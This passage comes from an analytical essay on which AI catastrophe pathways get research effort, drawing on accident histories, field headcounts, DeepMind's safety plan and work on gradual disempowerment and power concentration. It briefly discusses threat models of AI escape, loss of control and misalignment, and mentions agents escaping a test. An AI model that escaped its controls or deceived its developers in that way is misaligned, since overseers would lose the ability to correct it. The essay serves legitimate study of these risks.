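| Precursor tracking | Three Mile Island, Texas City, cockpit doors, OpenAI's tests | The 2001 hijackings and Fukushima, unless it included foreign events |
| Covert tests and attacker-side planning | The 2001 hijackings, cockpit doors, OpenAI's tests | Fukushima, Three Mile Island and Texas City, which had no attacker |
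| Stress tests | Fukushima, Texas City, OpenAI's tests | Cockpit doors |

These judgements are probably generous, because a method is easier to apply well when one knows the answer. The entry for stress tests and cockpit doors shows that a method can also mislead. In 2002 a tester would most likely have assumed that a hijacker had broken through the door, and asked for a stronger one.

An American programme that counted foreign events would have had at least one precursor of the 11 September hijackings. Dzakovic lists a mid-1990s plan, which French commandos stopped, to crash a hijacked airliner into the Eiffel Tower.

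### Getting a finding to somebody who can act

These methods can find an open pathway, but they do not close it. Dzakovic says he sent a memo about the Red Team's results to the FAA's administrator in 1998 and got no reply. He and a former colleague then went to the inspector general's office, where, by his account, a senior official said the political situation between the two agencies made action impossible. He says staff at the General Accounting Office were concerned but told him they had no authority to change anything, and members of the congressional committees that oversaw the FAA did nothing after he took the documents to them. In its letter, the Office of Special Counsel does not confirm these meetings, but it faults the government for failing to name the managers responsible or hold them to account.

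Other programmes have a fixed path for their findings. The NRC sends every precursor analysis to the plant's owner, who has 30 days to comment, and reports significant ones to Congress. This guarantees that somebody reads the analysis, but not that anyone pays for changes. The European stress tests went further because the regulators who received the results could order changes at the plant owners' expense.

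No process ensured that the problems the Red Team found were fixed. The people who read its reports did not check for repairs, and better screening would have cost the airlines money, since they paid the screening companies.

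## Pathways that AI safety work covers and may be missing

Methods for finding an open pathway help only if somebody applies them to that pathway. In AI safety, whether anyone does depends on how a small number of people divide their time. The latest estimate of the field's size, from September 2025, is about 1,100 people.

### How researchers divide their time

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that there are about 600 technical researchers and about 500 people in policy, advocacy and similar work. In 2022 the same author estimated 300 and 100. These are full-time equivalents. The author used an AI search tool to look for organisations, estimated staff numbers from their websites, and gave each organisation a single category.

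The table adds up the post's entries for technical organisations that were still active in 2025.

| Category | Full-time equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 210 | 34% |
| Interpretability (how a model produces its outputs) | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations (what a model can do or tends to do) | 100 | 16% |
| Safety of language models | 82 | 13% |
| AI security | 21 | 3% |
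| AI control (limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do) | 11 | 2% |
| Safety of several AI systems interacting | 11 | 2% |
| Lock-in (how a bad state of affairs could become permanent) | 2 | 0.3% |
| Everything else | 65 | 10% |

The miscellaneous total is at least 10 too high because the list includes Apart Research twice. More importantly, most of the categories describe research methods, not dangers. Interpretability, for example, could help against a model that deceives its developers or one that helps criminals. The list also gives each organisation only one category, so all 40 of the Anthropic researchers it counts fall under interpretability. The policy list is even less informative, since it uses labels such as "governance" and "advocacy".

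Readers of the post pointed out errors in both directions. One worked at a Cambridge research centre listed with 25 people and guessed that only a quarter of them worked on the risks of advanced AI. Another argued that the total was probably too low because it left out academics who work on safety outside safety organisations.

Counts of papers include work by many of these academics. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, or roughly 1,300 papers that year. Each paper could have only one main subject. Silva counted misalignment, misuse and loss of control as safety, and discrimination and loss of privacy as ethics.

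Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Silva argues that the usual definition of safety determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe, and that it leaves out harm to Black people. A separate field studies discrimination, so these figures do not show that researchers as a whole neglect it. But *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which examined 6,442 papers, found that researchers mostly stay within their own field and that a few authors provide most of the links between the two. Researchers in one field could therefore know a pathway well while those in the other overlook it.

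Companies and universities also publish on different subjects. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,178 safety and reliability papers published by five AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them before release. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes problems after release, such as persuasion, misinformation, and errors in medicine or finance.

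A count of papers measures what companies publish, which may differ from what they do. Companies can see how customers use their models without writing a paper about it. A count also would not have shown whether OpenAI had switched on its monitors in July 2026.

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* sorts the year's research by topic and lists 34 papers on testing capabilities, 13 on testing autonomy and six on testing knowledge of biological and chemical weapons. The number for weapons may be low partly because detailed tests of such knowledge are dangerous to publish. The post introducing the review warns that its authors are not specialists in most of the topics and spent only about two hours on each entry.

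These counts show that most technical effort goes into studying and testing models, but they are too coarse to show how much protection each pathway receives. None of them measures money, and all of them end before the incidents of July 2026.

### What Google DeepMind left out

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, intends to prevent severe harm, meaning incidents serious enough to significantly harm humanity. Shah and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they think such systems could plausibly exist by 2030.

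They describe four areas of risk and work on two.

| Area | What happens | In the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent | Yes |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend | Yes |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without realising it, for example by overloading a power line that needed repair | No |
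| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact in a harmful way, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it | No |

Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside because they involve no adversary, so ordinary safety engineering should work. They argue that such practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though partly because the paper sets such a high bar for severe harm. The six historical and recent cases do not contradict this, since none harmed humanity as a whole.

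They leave out structural risks for a different reason. They describe these as a much bigger category in which each risk often needs its own solution, which may be a new norm or institution that an AI developer can't easily create. They add that some of their technical work would still help, for instance by letting regulators require a model to follow particular rules.

This exclusion is closer to an accepted pathway than a neglected one, because the plan names the structural risks and explains why it leaves them out. The reason is that others are better placed to act, not that the risks are small, and the plan does not estimate their size. The exclusion is reasonable for a laboratory's technical plan, but there is a danger that nobody else will take responsibility for these risks, as happened with the Reactor Safety Study's finding about small leaks.

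### Gradual loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes the best-known argument about a structural risk. It argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without an AI system rebelling or AI advancing suddenly. In this scenario, as AI surpasses human experts at more kinds of work, employers replace workers with it, and people take part in fewer economic decisions. AI-generated material increasingly shapes culture. Governments rely on AI to run their bureaucracies, which may become efficient but leave citizens little say. Each step can look sensible to the people who take it.

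The evidence consists mainly of current trends and earlier research on how AI affects the economy, culture and government separately. Nobody has observed the whole pathway. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) offers the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as a partial precedent. A single large sell order set off selling by automated trading programs, and American shares lost almost $1 trillion in value and rebounded in less than half an hour. The crash was fast, but traders had taken years to hand so much of the market to algorithms. It is a weak precedent for permanent loss, because the market recovered and people remained in charge of it.

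In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the gradual scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People who see their influence shrinking can protest, organise or demand new laws. Their expectations also change events, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of AI could therefore cause a conflict long before people lost their influence, and Jedlička concludes that the scenario is unlikely to unfold as described.

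This objection makes a smooth decline less likely, but Jedlička expects that the conflict itself could cause major disruption. The objection also assumes that people will still have the means to resist. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so it would achieve little at a company that could run without them. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people would resist while they still had the means, and neither side has evidence that settles it.

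The headcount lists two people working on lock-in, at one organisation. The true number is certainly larger, because economists, lawyers and political scientists study parts of this pathway without calling their work AI safety. One reader of the headcount described a "gigantic" social science literature on AI governance.

### Seizing power with AI's help

People could also use AI to take power deliberately. Someone who attempts a coup usually needs the help of soldiers, police officers and officials, any of whom may refuse. If AI systems did much of their work, these refusals would be less of an obstacle. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, classifies the concentration of power as a systemic risk and counts a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential catastrophe, alongside human extinction.

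Work on one pathway could make another more dangerous. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that AGI aligned with human goals would still create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. A system that reliably does what its controllers want is also more useful to a controller who wants to be a dictator. Similarly, the cockpit door kept out hijackers but also protected a pilot who meant to crash. The paper also suggests that some approaches to alignment could avoid this effect, and that technical controls and good governance would reduce the danger.

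Google DeepMind's categories do not fully cover this pathway. Its definitions of misuse and misalignment include only harm that the developer did not intend, so neither would apply if a company's leader used its AI to seize power. It also wouldn't be the AI's mistake, or a structural risk if stopping that one person would have prevented it. Shah and colleagues say that their list is not exhaustive, so this gap does not contradict their account.

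Some of the proposed barriers would still help. Limiting how many people can copy or change a model on their own authority could stop a single employee from stealing it, but would do much less against the executives who decide who has access. Restricting a dangerous model to a few vetted users also keeps it from criminals, but concentrates its abilities among fewer people. Removing the restrictions would not solve this problem, since criminals would then benefit.

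The evidence that people could use AI to seize power is mostly reasoning by analogy. Chin cites the Chilean coup of 1973, which led to 17 years of military dictatorship, as a precedent for a takeover by AI itself. The coup is at least as good a precedent for a takeover by people using AI. But Chin gives the use of AI by authoritarian rulers only one sentence, in a note on risks similar to biological weapons. The headcount has no category for this pathway. Some of the listed policy organisations may study it, but their labels do not show which.

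### Failure inside the companies

The other proposed gap is the organisations that build AI. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are prone to the same kind of decline in standards that came before earlier technological disasters. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalisation of deviance" to describe how people come to treat a breach of safety standards as normal because nothing bad has happened yet. She was studying the Challenger space shuttle, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights, but every safe return made the next launch easier to approve.

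Barkett and colleagues name four causes of this decline:

1. **Pressure to produce.** NASA had already postponed the launch several times, and AI companies compete with one another while their governments compete too.
2. **False assurance from past success.** When a company releases a model and no disaster follows, people treat this as proof that both the model and its tests were good.
3. **Structural secrecy.** Information about a danger stays in one department because of the way the organisation divides its work.
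4. **Weaker independent oversight.** Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice in 2018 and 2019. AI companies similarly write, test and enforce their own safety frameworks.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is good evidence for structural secrecy, because one OpenAI team's warning did not reach another team. The historical evidence is more mixed. Barkett and colleagues attribute Three Mile Island to informal workarounds that had become routine, but the Kemeny Commission put more weight on training and control-room design. A better example from that plant is the hot pipe that operators had stopped treating as a warning.

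They acknowledge that their three cases show how such a decline works, but not how often it ends in disaster. They also cite a review of 33 studies in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and healthcare that found signs of this kind of decline in every sector. As with the six cases, there is no figure for how common these signs are in organisations that never have a disaster.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that many disasters came from known hazards that people left unaddressed for social, political and economic reasons. It also argues that AI safety research concentrates on parts of a system, such as the model, its test scores and its filters, while accidents often come from the way parts, people and incentives combine. System-theoretic process analysis starts from the same view of accidents.

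One of their examples is an American program that chose patients for extra medical care. Its developers were concerned about bias, but they used the cost of a patient's past care to measure how ill the patient was. Less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same conditions, so the program underestimated how much care they needed. It predicted cost as intended, and the harm came from the choice of what to predict.

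Kroll and colleagues also reject the study of "existential risk" from future AI, because they think it distracts from the systems people use today. Their evidence does not require this conclusion, because poor communication inside a company can lead to a biased medical program or allow agents to escape a test. Their claim that AI safety ignores organisations is also too strong as of late 2026, since OpenAI now requires safety cases and has agreed to outside examination.

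Dedicated effort still looks small. The headcount lists one organisation as "whistleblower support", with five people, and another as "watchdog", with one. The real number is higher, because groups such as METR also examine companies.

Unlike the other proposed gaps, organisational failure can weaken the barriers on many pathways at once, which makes it more a possible common-cause failure than a separate pathway. For example, a company that ignores warnings from its own staff may fail to stop a criminal, an escaping model or a careless employee. Grey and Segerie similarly call accidents and corporate indifference "risk amplifiers".

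### A coverage grid

A simple way to compare coverage is a grid with pathways down the side and barriers and effort across the top. As a starting point, Chin traces six catastrophic risks from hazard to harm and suggests where people could intervene. The last column reflects Chin's remark that companies usually base their capability tests on the first three risks. The "not usually" entries are inferences from that remark.

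| Pathway | Early barriers | Later barriers | Do companies test for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | Limit what AI design tools can do | Make a pandemic less likely or less severe | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Limit what models can do | Stronger defences and ways to limit damage | Yes |
| Sudden loss of control | Halt development as AI approaches dangerous levels of automated research | Few | Yes |
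| Gradual loss of control | Difficult, because people want capable AI | Manage how AI enters society and meet people's basic needs | Not usually |
| Environmental harm | More efficient training and data centres | Clean energy and removal of carbon from the air | Not usually |
| War between rival states | Better relations between states | The same | Not usually |

Companies test for the pathways that depend most directly on what a model can do, and developers can act on these early. Governments, employers and energy suppliers control most of the barriers on the other three. What companies test for therefore seems to depend more on who can act than on which danger is greatest. Environmental harm is a partial exception, because developers could reduce it by building more efficient data centres, but testing a model's abilities would not reveal it.

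The next table fills in the row for gradual loss of control, one step at a time.

| Step | Possible barrier | Who would run it | Effort today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies build AI that can do most jobs | Limits on what they build | Developers and governments | Guess: very little for this purpose, because customers want these abilities |
| Employers replace workers | Rules on how AI enters workplaces | Governments, employers and unions | Guess: considerable research by economists, outside the safety counts |
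| People can't afford basic needs | Income that does not depend on a job | Governments | Guess: existing welfare systems would help, but they were not designed for job losses on this scale |
| People lose their influence permanently | Decisions that only people may make | Parliaments and courts | Two researchers on lock-in, according to the headcount. Guess: more in law and political science |

The only effort counted in this row is two people, and the rest is guesswork. The row is mainly useful for showing what to find out next and which barriers nobody is clearly responsible for. A search of the legal literature could show that lock-in does not urgently need more researchers, though the entry might suggest that it does.

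The grid is incomplete, as was the coastal power plant's fault tree, which left out the flood. The grid has no row for people seizing power with AI's help. Chin warns that the six risks are not a complete list, that each model shows only one possible scenario, and that none of them has a probability.

### Reasons to leave a pathway with little effort

A nearly empty row may reflect a sensible decision. Suppose that one pathway has a 5% chance of leading to a catastrophe, another has a 10% chance, and the two are independent. Ten additional researchers could reduce the smaller risk to 4% or the larger one to 9.8%. Working on the smaller risk would reduce the total from 14.5% to 13.6%, while working on the larger would reduce it only to 14.3%. The researchers should therefore work on the smaller risk.

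Google DeepMind gives this kind of reason for leaving out structural risks. Shah and colleagues also prefer methods that developers can quickly add to their current model training, because powerful AI might arrive soon. Setting up a new international institution might take too long.

The 9.8% is the weak point, because nobody can know how much ten researchers would achieve on a pathway that hardly anyone has studied. The first few may find the easiest improvements, like the cottage owners' window lock. It would make sense to have a few people study the pathway before deciding, and to publish the estimate so that others can criticise it. FAA officials relied on a similarly doubtful estimate when they gave priority to stopping bombs.

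Claims of neglect need the same scrutiny, because they often come from people who work on the subject they consider neglected and know its dangers better than those of other subjects. Strauss and colleagues, for example, belong to a project that campaigns for AI companies to disclose more, and they conclude that outsiders need more of the companies' data. They may be right, but they don't estimate how much harm each kind of work prevents, so their figures cannot show that a researcher would do more good studying released products than testing models before release.

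### Whether accident analogies hold for AI

Another objection is that reactors and refineries are poor guides to AI. The closest systematic study is *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), which reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Most of these works concern weapons, arms races and treaties, but one of the review's four groups covers domestic safety regulation, which is closer to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima.

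Critics of the nuclear analogy say nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, and it depends more on private companies. It is changing quickly, and people disagree more about its risks.

Hatz replies that analogies can be useful even if the two technologies aren't alike. They supply concepts, show which policies failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. For example, the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of nuclear technology, failed. According to one of the reviewed works, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The lesson is that rivals are unlikely to accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Because this lesson is about how governments behave, it doesn't require AI to resemble nuclear technology.

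This defence limits how the analogy can be used, because an analogy that is useful whether or not it fits can't be evidence for a prediction. The nuclear comparison can suggest that a company should ask who receives its safety warnings, but it can't show how likely a disaster is if nobody receives them.

The same limit applies to the accident cases. Lessons about people carry over best, since an AI company also has departments, deadlines and managers who may not hear bad news. Kroll and colleagues go further and call it a mistake to treat AI as so new that established ideas about safety no longer apply. Barkett and colleagues think the youth of AI companies makes the danger greater, because NASA and Boeing had decades of experience and mature procedures to depart from. But the companies' youth also makes the comparison less certain, because nobody knows how well accidents in mature industries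 describe companies little more than a decade old.

Frequencies carry over to AI much less well. The NRC can compare ten years of precursors because the same reactors run for decades and their operators must report incidents. AI companies replace their leading models within months, and each new model may be able to do something the last one could not. A year without incidents is therefore even weaker evidence of safety at an AI company than at a refinery.
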